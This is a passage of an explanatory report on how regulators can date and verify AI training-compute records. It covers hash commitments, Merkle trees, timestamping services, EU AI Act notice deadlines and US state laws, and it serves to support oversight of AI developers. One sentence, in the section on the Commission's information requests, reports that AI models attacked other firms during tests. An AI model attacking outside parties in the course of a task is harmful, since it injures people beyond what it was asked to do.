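# How regulators verify when compute-use and training-run records were created

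## What has to be verified, and why software logs are hard to date

A rule on artificial intelligence may require a developer to tell a regulator how much computing power it used to train a model, and when. The developer's statement is a declaration, and the verifier is the regulator or whoever checks the declaration on its behalf. Such rules tend to set deadlines, so the date of a record can matter as much as its content. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, notes that the EU, the US and China already have self-reporting requirements for developers, and that self-reporting does not replace outside checks. The date of a record has to be checked separately from its figures, because a computer file carries no reliable sign of its age.

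Suppose that in June a developer files a log, the detailed record that its machines made of a training run. According to the log, the run used 10,000 chips, began on 4 January and ended on 14 March. The rule covers runs that end after 1 April, so a March end date would exempt this one. The verifier's only evidence for the dates is the log itself and the developer's word.

A training run is the long computation that produces a model, which consists largely of numbers called weights, often many billions of them. The computer repeatedly feeds the model a batch of data, measures the error in its outputs, and adjusts the weights slightly. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes, counted in FLOP, which are single operations on decimal numbers. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for monitoring the chips used in large runs, puts the speed of one Nvidia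 H100 chip at about 10^15 FLOP per second. Ten thousand of these chips running for seventy days at 40 per cent of that rate (an assumption for this example) would perform about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

During a training run, software logs the time and error of each step, which chips were working, and any failures. The developer also saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state, at intervals so that a crash does not lose the whole run. The part of the run between two checkpoints is called a segment. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for one scientist to verify another's training, stores the weights at both ends of each segment, the internal state of the procedure that adjusts them, and the list of batches in between. Someone else can then rerun the segment from these records. A declaration is much shorter than a log. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026), a proposal for signed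 statements about a model's origin, lists what a declaration might include: the identity of the data and code, software versions, the main settings, the type of chip, start and end times, and a fingerprint of the log.

That fingerprint is a hash, a short string computed from the file. Changing one digit in an enormous log changes the hash, and nobody has a practical way to find a second file with the same hash. The developer can therefore hand over the hash now and the file a year later, and the verifier can check that it is the same file. Handing over the hash is called a commitment. The hash reveals practically nothing of the file's content, which matters to a developer whose data and methods are trade secrets. One hash can also cover thousands of files. The developer hashes each file, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains. In *OVIG* (2026),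 a protocol for checking training by an outside provider, the provider commits to its saved states before anyone selects the stretches of training to inspect, so it cannot change those states after learning which stretches were selected.

A commitment fixes a log's content but doesn't show when the commitment was made. A hash computed in June from a log with March dates looks the same as one computed in March. The date therefore has to come from someone other than the developer. With a timestamp, this third party receives the hash and records when it arrived.

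### Four questions about one filing date

The June filing raises four questions, and it is easy to run them together:

- Did the log exist by the date claimed for it?
- Did the developer make it no earlier than the events it describes?
- Is it true?
- Did the developer leave anything out?

In the invented case, the verifier can confirm only that the log existed in June. The developer could have typed the entry "14 March" in May. If the developer had handed over the file's hash on 15 March, the verifier could confirm that the file existed by then, whatever it contained. A late log isn't necessarily false. An engineer who pieces the record together from backups in May may get every figure right, but the log will still fail the existence check because it wasn't written in March.

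A verifier has to check that a record was not created too early. A developer could write the log for January to March in December, commit to it, and then spend those months using the chips for something it does not want to declare. Or it could take the genuine log of last year's run and change the dates. In either case, the file would exist by March and the developer could submit its hash on time. To rule this out, the verifier needs something in the record that nobody could have known before January.

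A developer can file a false log on time, so verifying when a record was created does not establish that it is true. Drug regulators have long experience with this problem. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set out its expectations for manufacturers' records in *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), where CGMP means current good manufacturing practice. According to FDAnews' *FDA Releases Data Integrity Guidance in Q&A Format*, the agency wants data to be attributable, legible, contemporaneously recorded, original or a true copy, and accurate. The agency's own cases show why "contemporaneously recorded" and "accurate" are separate requirements. In an account of FDA warning letters since 2014, the law firm Alston & Bird (2018) mentions batch records signed by people who had not done the review, and steps entered as done that nobody had performed.

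Training logs are open to the same abuse. Nguyen and colleagues fabricated runs by replaying genuine statistics from honest training, and none of the statistical detectors they tried rated the fakes as more anomalous than honest runs. A test for exact repetition catches figures that were simply copied, but a forger can evade it by adding a little noise. The networks they tested were tiny, with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, and forging a full-size log might introduce detectable errors that their fakes avoided. Still, it is hard to see why size alone would make invented figures look less natural. A verifier may therefore know to the minute when a file was created without knowing whether the training it describes took place.

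Finally, even if the log existed in March, was not written in advance, and is true in every line, the developer may have trained a second model on other chips without declaring it. The developer's records would then be "correct" but not "complete", a distinction that Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which uses it for nuclear declarations. They divide completeness into two parts. The verifier must rule out undeclared work in the computing clusters it knows about, and must also rule out the existence of clusters it does not know about. Harack, Trager and colleagues explain in *Verification for International AI Governance* that completeness is harder to verify than correctness, because a developer can show that something exists by producing it, but showing that nothing else like it exists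 takes a lot of evidence of different kinds.

The nuclear record supports them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the IAEA's earlier inspection system, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Correct accounts of the declared sites did not reveal the others, and Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections.

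### Why a container is easier to date than a log

A sealed container has weight and can be in only one place at a time. To be in a warehouse in March, it must have travelled there, which involved a lorry, a crane, a gate and several people. Anyone who wants to falsely claim in June that it arrived in March has to alter evidence that other people hold.

Nuclear material is an extreme case of this. Baker observes that uranium and plutonium are relatively rare and emit radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. States declare how much they hold and where, and inspectors measure it on site. The opening stock, plus what came in, less what went out, should equal what the inspectors find. Some plants also submit "mailbox" declarations of their stock before they know when an inspector will come. If the records look doubtful, inspectors can check the material itself. Baker and colleagues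 note that the IAEA commonly responds to some kinds of ambiguous findings by redoing the physical inventory, though this is slow and costly.

FDAnews' *Draft Guidance Seeks to Clarify Basics of Data Integrity* relays an FDA example in which a bound notebook stamped for official use visibly shows tampering or a missing page. The evidence is in the binding and the ink, which a digital document doesn't have.

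A log has none of these advantages for the verifier. Anyone can copy it, and the copy is identical to the original. Anyone with access to the storage can edit it without leaving a trace, and a short program can generate a plausible log after the fact with almost no effort. The developer's own administrators set the clock that supplies its timestamps, so if they turn the clock back to March, every new file gets a March date. No conservation law ties most of the log's figures, such as the error at step 40,000, to anything outside the file.

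Regulators have tried to make up for this with more software. According to FDAnews, the FDA expects electronic records to have an audit trail, which is a secure, computer-generated, time-stamped history that lets an inspector reconstruct who created, changed or deleted what. This is a good defence against a careless or dishonest employee, but a weaker one against the firm, which runs the software. The FDA letters that Alston & Bird describe include cases in which firms disabled the audit trail at the time of the inspection. Hashes are a better defence, within limits. *AIBoMGen* (2026), a system that records hashes of files during training, lets a verifier detect any later change to them. But this kind of check covers only what happens after the system has computed the hash, so it cannot reveal a file that was false from the start, or one that a developer produced in May on a machine whose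 clock showed March.

A model's weights are one part of the record that takes a lot of computation to fake. Shavit points out that a particular set of weights is the nearly deterministic result of particular data, settings and random starting values, and that training would be extremely unlikely to produce it any other way. Showing that one checkpoint leads to the next is therefore some evidence that somebody did the training, though researchers have built logs that pass such tests with less computation than honest training requires. Verifiers can usefully repeat only short segments of a run, because repeating all of it would take as much computation as the original, and two honest runs from different random starting points end with different weights.

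Dating records poses a more basic problem, however, because weights contain no physical trace of when they were computed. If a developer relabels checkpoints from a May run as coming from March, a verifier who repeats a segment of the training will still get a match. The match shows that the computation can lead from one checkpoint to the next, but not when it was first run.

Chip-hours are the closest thing a verifier has to a conserved quantity. The UN Scientific Advisory Board calls computing power detectable, excludable and quantifiable, unlike data and algorithms, which are easy to copy and share. Harack and colleagues point out that because the stock of chips is finite, every hour the verifier can attribute to a declared activity leaves less room for an undeclared one. In the invented case, the declared run used 10,000 chips for seventy days, or 16.8 million chip-hours. If the developer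 owns 12,000 chips, it had about 20.2 million chip-hours available, which leaves about 3.4 million unexplained. At the same efficiency, a hidden run could be at most one fifth the size of the declared one.

The same calculation makes a false date harder to defend. If a run took place from mid-March to late May, a developer who backdates it to January must fit it into a month when the chips may have been busy with other work, and must also invent other work for them in April and May. This check works only if the verifier has a reliable count of the chips, and figures for the chips and their activity that do not come from the log. Harack and colleagues concede that secret chip production would make the account misleading.

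### When does a training run begin and end?

A shipment has a single arrival date, but it is often unclear what counts as a training "run", and some disputes about a run's date are really about what the word means. Nguyen and colleagues stress that developers rarely know the final design, settings or procedure until they have tried training. In their scheme, the scientist explores freely, with no record, and posts a full plan for each attempt that a colleague is to verify. The ledger keeps every posted attempt, including rejected ones. This gives each attempt a clear beginning but leaves out all the work that came before it.

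In the invented case, the training run also went through some ordinary interruptions and changes. On 2 February the error rose sharply, and the engineers went back to the checkpoint of 30 January. From 20 February they trained two versions in parallel on different mixtures of data, and on 10 March they averaged their weights and continued training from the result. The main computation stopped on 14 March. Fine-tuning, the further training that shapes how a model behaves, lasted from 20 March to 28 May and took place partly in another data centre.

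If fine-tuning is a separate activity, the run ended on 14 March and the rule does not apply. If fine-tuning is part of the run, the run ended on 28 May and the rule applies. Somebody also has to decide whether the three discarded days count towards the compute total, and whether to add both versions or only one. The developer can file an honest log that stops on 14 March and still be in breach. Timestamps cannot settle a dispute over what counts as part of the run, even when both parties accept them. The share of compute used in each phase also shifts as methods change. Harack and colleagues divide a model's life into training, fine-tuning and inference (the use of the finished model), and note that recent "reasoning" models may have moved a good deal of computation into inference.

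A training run is also harder to date when it is spread over several sites, because each site has its own log and clock, and the earliest start may be at one site and the latest finish at another. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several modest sites, with perhaps 5,000 chips each, might carry out a large run together, and they expect anyone who means to break an agreement covertly to do this. Harack and colleagues go further and assume, as a deliberately pessimistic premise, that spreading the work over distant data centres will reduce efficiency only slightly. Shavit adds that several developers might each lend a small share of their chips to a common run, so that none of them appears to be doing anything large.

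The definition has to be part of the remedy. Baker and colleagues count chips in many locations as one cluster if a single entity controls them. They also suggest setting thresholds with a margin, since a small undeclared use in one place and a small false declaration in another may add up to a large violation. A definition that covers a model across sites and phases will catch more than one based on a single building, but it also requires the developer to keep far more records consistent with each other.

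### The domestic and the international setting

How much proof a verifier needs depends on whom it can trust. Shavit distinguishes oversight within a country from oversight between countries. In both cases, he assumes that a party may gain from breaking the rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant.

A domestic regulator can require firms to keep records and can seek civil or criminal penalties for false ones. It can also choose which sources to rely on, such as a timestamp service under its own jurisdiction, the national time standard, or a chip manufacturer it has reason to trust. If a company forges records, its employees may tell the regulator, and its directors risk prosecution for the forgery as well as the original breach. A fairly simple technical trail may then be enough, because the developer cannot be sure that the regulator will see no other evidence.

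Rival states have no common court, and each must consider that the other government may have helped falsify a log, so neither has reason to accept the other's clocks. A chip can sign statements about the software it runs, but Shavit reports that hardware-security specialists generally think an owner with unlimited physical access can undermine this. He therefore wants inspectors to examine a sample of chips for damage. Baker and colleagues note that a state may also distrust the factory that made the chips. For verification between rivals, the UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests that several parties audit the hardware and software for hidden back doors. It reports that expert estimates of what it would take to build verification into the hardware range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

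Most of the methods have a version for each setting, and the table shows these versions side by side. In the table, "re-execution" means rerunning a segment from its first checkpoint to see whether it leads to the second.

| Method | Domestic regulator | Rival states |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps on hashes | The regulator's own receipt, or a service under national law | Several services in different countries, or a public record that neither side controls |
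| Random values that the developer must build into its records | A number that the regulator sends | A random beacon (a public source of values that nobody can know in advance), or a number to which both sides contribute |
| Measurement at the data centre | Electricity meters and the operator's records, with penalties for false readings | Power sensors and network taps (devices that copy the data passing through a cable) that both sides have examined |
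| Unpredictable audits | Visits under statutory powers | Inspections on terms fixed by treaty |
| Re-execution of segments | A laboratory that the regulator runs or approves | A data centre that both sides trust |
| Records made by the chip itself | Useful where the regulator trusts the manufacturer | Weak without physical inspection for tampering |
| People | Orders for documents, sworn testimony, protection for whistleblowers | Interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence services |

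The entries for rival states are mostly more demanding, and several depend on equipment or institutions that do not exist yet. They may still be achievable. Shavit recalls that Russia allowed random American inspections of its missiles under the START treaties in exchange for certainty about American missiles. Scher and Thiergart argue that access can often substitute for missing technology, because inspectors who may enter a data centre and count the chips can rely less on the chips themselves. They also expect many of the same mechanisms to be useful for domestic regulation. The UN Scientific Advisory Board would begin with self-reporting and cryptographic audit trails while the hardware is being developed.

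Some cases fall between the two settings. A developer may answer to a regulator at home but rent its chips in another country, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions as a way around checks that rely on the hardware's location. The regulator can still punish the company for a false log, but the other government decides whether the regulator can send anyone to read the meter.

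## Which records must be filed, and when the deadline starts

The EU's AI Act is the main law that requires developers to report training compute to a regulator. A developer must file one estimate and an explanation of it, and the deadline depends on what the developer knew about its own plans. California and New York also use compute to decide which developers their AI safety laws cover, but neither state requires them to file the figure.

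The European Commission, which enforces this part of the AI Act, publishes the text article by article in the version of 27 July 2026. Under *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Such a model is classed as one "with systemic risk", and its developer must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. Under *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model passes the threshold or it "becomes known" that it will. The Commission is reviewing the threshold, so it may change.

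According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the notice should give the compute in FLOP to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describe how the developer arrived at the number. The guidelines do not list the log, the start and end dates of the run, or the date of the developer's estimate. A verifier could therefore receive a complete notice and still be unable to check whether it came on time.

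A second record, the technical documentation, stays with the developer until the Commission's AI Office asks for it. The developer must draw up this documentation for each model on the EU market and keep it up to date. In the text published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, Annex XI to the Act lists the contents, which include the compute, the training time and the energy consumption. "Training time" can mean a duration, such as seventy days, without a calendar date. A developer that does not know how much energy the model consumed may calculate it from the compute, in which case the energy figure will agree with the declared compute even if the declared compute is wrong.

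### What counts as training compute

The Commission's guidelines describe two ways to make the estimate. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips (N), the time for which they ran in seconds (L), the peak speed of each chip (H) and the average share of that speed they achieved (U):

C = N × L × H × U

The architecture-based method works from the design of the model. For many large language models it comes to roughly

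C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters, essentially the model's weights, and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of text on which the model trains.

Under the first method, a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP corresponds to about 14,500 H100 chips running for sixty days at 40 per cent of their peak speed. Under the second, it corresponds to a model with 200 billion parameters (P) trained on 25 trillion tokens (D). The developer may use either method, but only the first involves time. If the developer reports 6 × P × D, the verifier can't tell how long the chips ran or compare the estimate with chip-hours or electricity use until it obtains more of the record.

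The developer should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, which resolves most of the disputes over the hypothetical June filing. The Commission treats everything the developer does to a model after the start of its large pre-training run, the main run on a broad body of data, as part of the same model's lifecycle. The fine-tuning from March to May therefore counts, as does the compute used to produce both versions whose weights the engineers averaged.

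The three days of training that the engineers discarded in February are harder to classify. The guidelines include compute that directly contributes to changes in the model's parameters, which those days did until the engineers went back to the earlier checkpoint. They exclude work that helps only because people learn from it. With 10,000 chips, the three days used about 10^24 FLOP, or 4 per cent of the total, so whether they count would make little difference in this case.

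Whether some compute counts depends on what the developer was trying to do. If it generates 100 samples of private training data and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. If a data-generation experiment fails and the developer discards the results, it need not count that compute. It may also leave out evaluations, exploratory research, and the training of a larger model from which the new one learns. A developer close to the threshold has a reason to call some of its work exploratory. A regulator can test that description only against records made at the time of the work, since a note written months later is weak evidence.

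The Commission accepts an error of up to 30 per cent of the reported estimate. For a planned run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, this cannot affect whether a notice is due, because 30 per cent less is 2.1 × 10^25, still more than twice the threshold. But a developer that estimates 8 × 10^24 may use 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold, and still be within the tolerance. The Commission therefore wants developers whose first estimate falls short of the threshold to keep monitoring their actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life. It also expects them to document their assumptions and uncertainties.

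### When do the two weeks begin?

Article 52 names two events, the crossing of the threshold and the moment when the crossing "becomes known" in advance, and these can be weeks apart. The Commission counts the deadline from the earlier one. *Recital 112*, on the site ai-act-law.eu, explains that developers can know in advance whether a model will pass the threshold because they allocate computing resources before training. The guidelines therefore tell developers to estimate the total compute before the large pre-training run starts, and to notify within two weeks if the estimate reaches the threshold.

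A developer might contest this reading because the guidelines refer to what it "can reasonably foresee", which is a lower standard than knowledge. Runs fail and budgets shrink, so a developer could argue that it only hoped to pass 10^25 FLOP and did not know that it would. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. Even so, the Commission's reading seems stronger, because the Act's words about advance knowledge would have no effect if the two weeks always ran from the date a model passed the threshold.

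Suppose the run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP uses 5 × 10^23 FLOP a day. It reaches 10^25 FLOP at the end of day 20 and finishes on day 60. In the table, day 0 is the day before training starts, and each deadline falls fourteen days after its event.

| Event that starts the two weeks | Day of the event | Notice due by |
|---|---|---|
| Management approves the compute budget for the full run | Day −30 | Day −16 |
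| The developer completes its estimate just before training | Day 0 | Day 14 |
| The run crosses 10^25 FLOP | Day 20 | Day 34 |

A developer that files on day 30 is four days early if the deadline runs from the crossing, sixteen days late if it runs from the estimate, and forty-six days late if it runs from the budget. The crossing date in the table is also approximate. If the true daily rate is up to 30 per cent above or below the estimate, the run could cross the threshold on any day from day 16 to day 29.

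Weekends may delay the deadlines slightly. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the European Commission's procedures for evaluating models and fining developers, starts time periods on the working day after the event. If day 20 is a Friday, the count starts on Monday, day 23. It is debatable whether this applies to the notice. The rule on time periods refers to the AI Act in general, but the regulation's first article limits its scope to evaluations and fines.

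Each starting point calls for different evidence. To date the crossing, the verifier needs the running total of compute, which means the log of training steps, the number of chips in use and the checkpoints. To date the developer's knowledge, it needs planning papers:

- the compute budget, and the minutes of the meeting that approved it
- every estimate made before the run, with its assumptions
- the reservation of the chips, or the contract with a cloud company
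- the settings file that fixed the number of training steps or tokens
- messages that show whether the plan was firm or one of several options

The contract is especially useful because the cloud company has a copy, which the developer cannot alter on its own.

Plans can also change during a run. If the developer first planned to use 8 × 10^24 FLOP and decided on day 10 to extend the run to 3 × 10^25, the Commission's approach would put the deadline at day 24. A developer that files late can use this as an excuse by writing a plan for a smaller run after the fact and claiming that it hadn't originally planned the extension.

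Here the developer wants its knowledge to look recent, which is harder to check than the June filing, where it wanted its record to look old. The developer can produce a genuine estimate from day 10, but that doesn't rule out an earlier one that it has withheld. The verifier therefore needs all of the planning papers, and again has to establish that the set is complete. It would help a good deal if developers had to file a commitment to their plan before every large run, including runs they expect to stay below the threshold, but the AI Act doesn't require this.

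The Commission has once counted the deadline from a fixed date, 2 August 2025, when the duties took effect. It expected developers that had already trained such a model for later release in the EU, or were training or planning one, to notify it within two weeks of that date. For newer models, the crossing date still matters legally, even where the notice was due earlier, because a developer that fails to notify still has the extra safety duties from the moment its model meets the condition in Article 51.

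### Receipts, retention periods and penalties

Developers must send their notices through EU SEND, an online platform that the European Commission says protects the confidentiality, integrity and authenticity of submissions. The implementing regulation has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. It requires the sender to use a qualified electronic signature, the type with the strictest requirements under EU law. The document then counts as received on the day the Commission sends an acknowledgement.

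If these rules extend to Article 52 notices, which is again uncertain, the developer gets an official receipt with a date it does not control. But a developer that uploads its notice on the last evening could then be late if the Commission acknowledges it the next morning. A file that will not open, or whose signature the Commission cannot verify, would count as not received, although the sender would get a reasonable time to fix the problem.

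A receipt of this kind is good evidence of when the notice arrived, but not of when the log or the planning papers were created, because the developer has not sent them. The developer could send their hashes with the notice or obtain a qualified timestamp for the records, which has a special status in EU courts, but the guidelines do not call for either.

The retention rules also don't clearly cover the raw log, the running total of compute or the minutes of a budget meeting. The AI Act requires a developer based outside the EU to appoint a representative there, who must keep a copy of the Annex XI documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. Signatories of the Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, keep earlier versions of their model documentation for the same period. Old versions can help a verifier see whether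 a developer later changed its compute figure or its training time.

Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct, or after the conduct stops if it was continuing. Each investigative step, such as a request for documents, restarts the five years, up to a maximum of ten, not counting time spent in court. Long before that period ends, a developer could delete the log that would prove the crossing date, and it is hard to identify a retention rule that the deletion would break.

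*Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the Act, which includes filing a notice late, and for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Negligence is enough for a fine, so a developer that files late because it carelessly miscounted its compute is at risk even if it never lied about a date. The Commission must take the duration of the breach into account, so the size of the fine may depend a great deal on whether the notice was sixteen days late or forty-six.

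### Does the Commission check the date?

The notice procedure does not require anyone to check when the developer made its estimate or when the run crossed the threshold, so the Commission would have to investigate to establish those dates. Under *Article 91*, it can request the developer's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The developer remains fully responsible for the contents of the reply, even if a lawyer replies on its behalf.

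This power appears wide enough to cover the planning papers and the logs, but the Commission has to know what to ask for. If it asked for "the compute estimate", the developer would supply the one it prefers. The developer would find it harder to be selective if the Commission asked for every estimate, budget and chip reservation from the six months before the run. The Commission can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, including its weights and the infrastructure that hosts it. That would help the Commission judge what the model can do, but not when the developer trained it.

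*Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Commission's research centre, discusses how to measure training compute and the challenges of verifying both declared and undeclared runs.

The Commission gained its powers to request information and impose fines on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August, in two sets. One dealt with the security of models, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than thirty companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The office asked them for those summaries and for an account of how they comply with copyright law.

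The Commission did not name the recipients at first. A later agency report, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, identified OpenAI and Anthropic as two of them and linked the requests to security risks as well as copyright. Both companies had admitted that their models attacked other firms during tests.

The subjects Mondaq lists do not include training compute or the dates of training runs. The requests do show that the Commission is willing to pursue missing documents soon after it gets the power to do so. However, a company that failed to publish a data summary is easy to identify, while a late compute notice is much less visible from outside.

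### The United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. The run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would fall well short. The law also covers a developer that has started training and intends to use that much compute, so a developer's plans can matter, as in the EU. Developers don't file compute records with the state. They publish a report when they release a model. The largest developers also publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

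California's reporting deadlines mostly apply to safety incidents. A developer must report a critical safety incident within fifteen days of discovering it, or within twenty-four hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the full version for five years, but this duty does not cover training logs. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The state receives no training records, so it issues no receipts for them and does not routinely check their dates.

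New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. Developers must report a safety incident within seventy-two hours of determining that one has occurred, and they also don't have to file their training compute. If officials in either state doubted a developer's claim to be below the threshold, they would have to investigate to find evidence. Illinois' SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, which could let an outsider see a developer's records. However, an auditor checking whether a company follows its safety policy has no particular reason to ask when the company created its training logs.

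In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring companies to report every quarter if they were training models with more than 10^26 operations, acquiring very large computing clusters, or planning to do either within six months. The proposal rested on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, and no final rule appears to have followed. Late reports would have been easy to spot because the quarterly deadlines would have been fixed. Under the AI Act, the verifier must first work out what the developer knew about its own plans, and when, to tell whether a report is late.

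## Showing that a record existed by a given date

A developer that wants to prove in June that its log existed in March needs a receipt from March. The method goes back to Haber and Stornetta (1991), two researchers at Bellcore, an American telephone research company. They wanted to date digital documents without relying on the paper or disk that held them. In their scheme, the user sends a timestamping service only the hash of a document, and the service links each timestamp to the one before it. In its simplest form, the link is

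h(n) = H( h(n−1) ‖ r(n) )

where H is the hash function, r(n) is the nth request together with its time, and ‖ means that the two strings are joined. If the service inserted a false March request in June, every later hash in the chain would change. Users who received timestamps in April and May would then hold values that no longer fit.

Mike Just's *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures* demonstrated that a single user working with the timestamping service could backdate a timestamp under Haber and Stornetta's scheme, though they had claimed that nobody could backdate a document even with the service's help. A chain protects against its own operator only if other people hold copies of it. Surety, a company that has used the idea since 1995, prints hashes from its chain in the New York Times, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document*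 (2020). Surety could not change an old entry unnoticed without also changing the newspapers other people hold.

### From log entry to receipt

The developer first has to choose an exact file format. If one program writes an error as 2.31 and another writes the same value as 2.310, the two hashes will differ. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo et al., 2026), which describes a scheme for valuing training data, puts the fields in a set order and rounds the model's weights to eight decimal places before hashing. Without a rule like this, an honest developer could fail the check years later because it had updated its software.

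The developer then hashes each log entry with SHA-256, a standard hash function that turns an entry of any length into 32 bytes. If the seventy-day run from January to March produced one entry about every six seconds, the log has about a million entries.

Next, the developer combines the hashes in pairs until one remains. The result is a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root. Suppose the log has eight entries and the verifier wants to see entry 3. The developer hands over that entry and the hashes of entry 4, the pair 1–2, and the group 5–8. The verifier hashes entry 3, joins the result to the hash of entry 4 and hashes again, then does the same with the other two hashes in turn. If the final value equals the root on the receipt, entry 3 was in the log when the developer committed to it.

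The three hashes are the entry's path. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the path, so a log of 2^20 entries (about a million) needs a path of 20 hashes, which takes 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. The developer can prove that the log contains an entry without showing the verifier any other entry or sending the hash of every entry, which would take about 34 megabytes.

When a level of the tree has an odd number of hashes, Xu and colleagues repeat the last one to make a pair. This leaves a loophole, because a list of three entries then has the same root as a list of four whose last entry repeats the third. The developer should therefore commit to the number of entries as well as the root.

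The developer sends the root to an outside party, which returns a dated receipt. The developer has to keep the receipt, and the log in exactly the format it hashed, because the receipt proves nothing useful if the log is lost.

The more often the developer sends a root, the more precisely a regulator can date the entries. A single root sent on 15 March shows that the whole log existed by then, but an engineer could have written the January entries on 14 March. If the developer sends a root every day, the regulator can tell that the entries for 4 January existed by 5 January. A day's log has about 14,400 entries, so the path from each entry to the root needs 14 hashes, or 448 bytes.

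A receipt can also become less reliable with age, because hash functions weaken and signing keys expire. This matters where a regulator may fine a developer up to ten years after the event. *Verifiable AI Governance and Data Privacy Records* (Reilly, 2026), a proposed format for registers of AI systems, handles weakening hash functions with a bridging record, which joins the last hash under the old function to the first record under the new one. The operator needs to have the bridging record timestamped under both functions while the old one is still sound.

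### Who should issue the receipt?

The simplest timestamp issuer is the verifier itself. It records when the root hash arrived and sends back a signed receipt, which protects the developer if the verifier later loses the entry or denies having received it. The verifier has to trust only its own clock and staff, but a foreign government has no reason to trust either.

RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001, describes how to request a timestamp from a timestamping authority, usually a company. The developer's software sends the root to the authority, which adds the time and a serial number, signs the result and sends it back, normally within moments. Anyone can check the signature later without contacting the authority. The standard does not require the authority to link its timestamps into a chain. Someone who steals the signing key, or an authority that colludes with the developer, can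 produce a timestamp in June that is dated March and looks the same as a genuine one.

Under the EU's eIDAS regulation, which covers electronic signatures and related services, some timestamping authorities are "qualified". They undergo audits, answer to a national supervisor and must use a time source linked to Coordinated Universal Time. Under Article 41, courts presume that a qualified timestamp shows the correct date and time and that the data bound to it are intact. Every member state must recognise qualified timestamps issued in any other. A court may not reject an ordinary timestamp merely because it is electronic or not qualified, but whoever relies on it must persuade the court that it is accurate.

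The presumption does not establish that the log is true or that the developer wrote it on the day of the timestamp. It tends to help the developer, which will usually be the party relying on the timestamp, because a verifier that doubts the date has to bring evidence against it. If a thief had used the provider's key, the presumption would cover the forged date until somebody proved the theft.

A public append-only log reduces reliance on one company's honesty. The log's operator regularly publishes a signed root of a Merkle tree that covers every submission so far. Anyone with two of these roots can use a short proof to check that the later tree contains the earlier one unchanged. The operator could still show one version of the log to the developer and another to the verifier. To prevent this, independent witnesses compare the roots they receive and sign the ones that agree. The scheme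 fails if the operator and enough witnesses collude.

A blockchain spreads the same job over a large network. Bitcoin's network adds a block of entries about every ten minutes. The participants who create the blocks set their times, and the rules allow a block's time to be up to two hours ahead of the network's, so Bitcoin can establish the day an entry was made but not the minute. Someone with most of the network's computing power could replace recent blocks, but to insert a March entry in June, they would have to redo three months of the network's work.

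| Issuer | What the verifier must trust | Time resolution | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's own register | Its own clock, staff and security | Seconds, or the day of acknowledgement | The regulator pays to run it | Outage, intrusion or a corrupt official |
| RFC 3161 authority | The authority's clock and signing key | Usually a second or better | Free or a small fee | A stolen key or collusion allows any date |
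| Qualified eIDAS provider | The same, with audits and state supervision | Usually a second or better | A small fee | The same, and the legal presumption protects the false date until someone rebuts it |
| Public log with witnesses | That the operator and enough witnesses do not collude | Up to about a day, depending on how often the log publishes a root | Often free to users, though somebody must fund the log and witnesses | Collusion, or closure of the log |
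| Blockchain | That no one controls most of the network | A few hours | A transaction fee, which many users can share | An attack on recent blocks, or decline of the network |

The choice should rarely depend on price. If a timestamp cost €1, hourly timestamps for the seventy-day run would cost €1,680, while the run itself would cost about €34 million at an assumed €2 per chip-hour.

A domestic regulator can reasonably start with its own register and have a qualified provider timestamp the register's root every day. Neither a dishonest official nor a dishonest provider could then backdate an entry alone. Reilly recommends using at least two independent timestamping services and would treat a simultaneous failure of both as a failed verification, not a temporary technical fault. Between rival states, a public log with witnesses on both sides seems better, because the date doesn't depend on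 any single government's clock or key.

### The WoSign case

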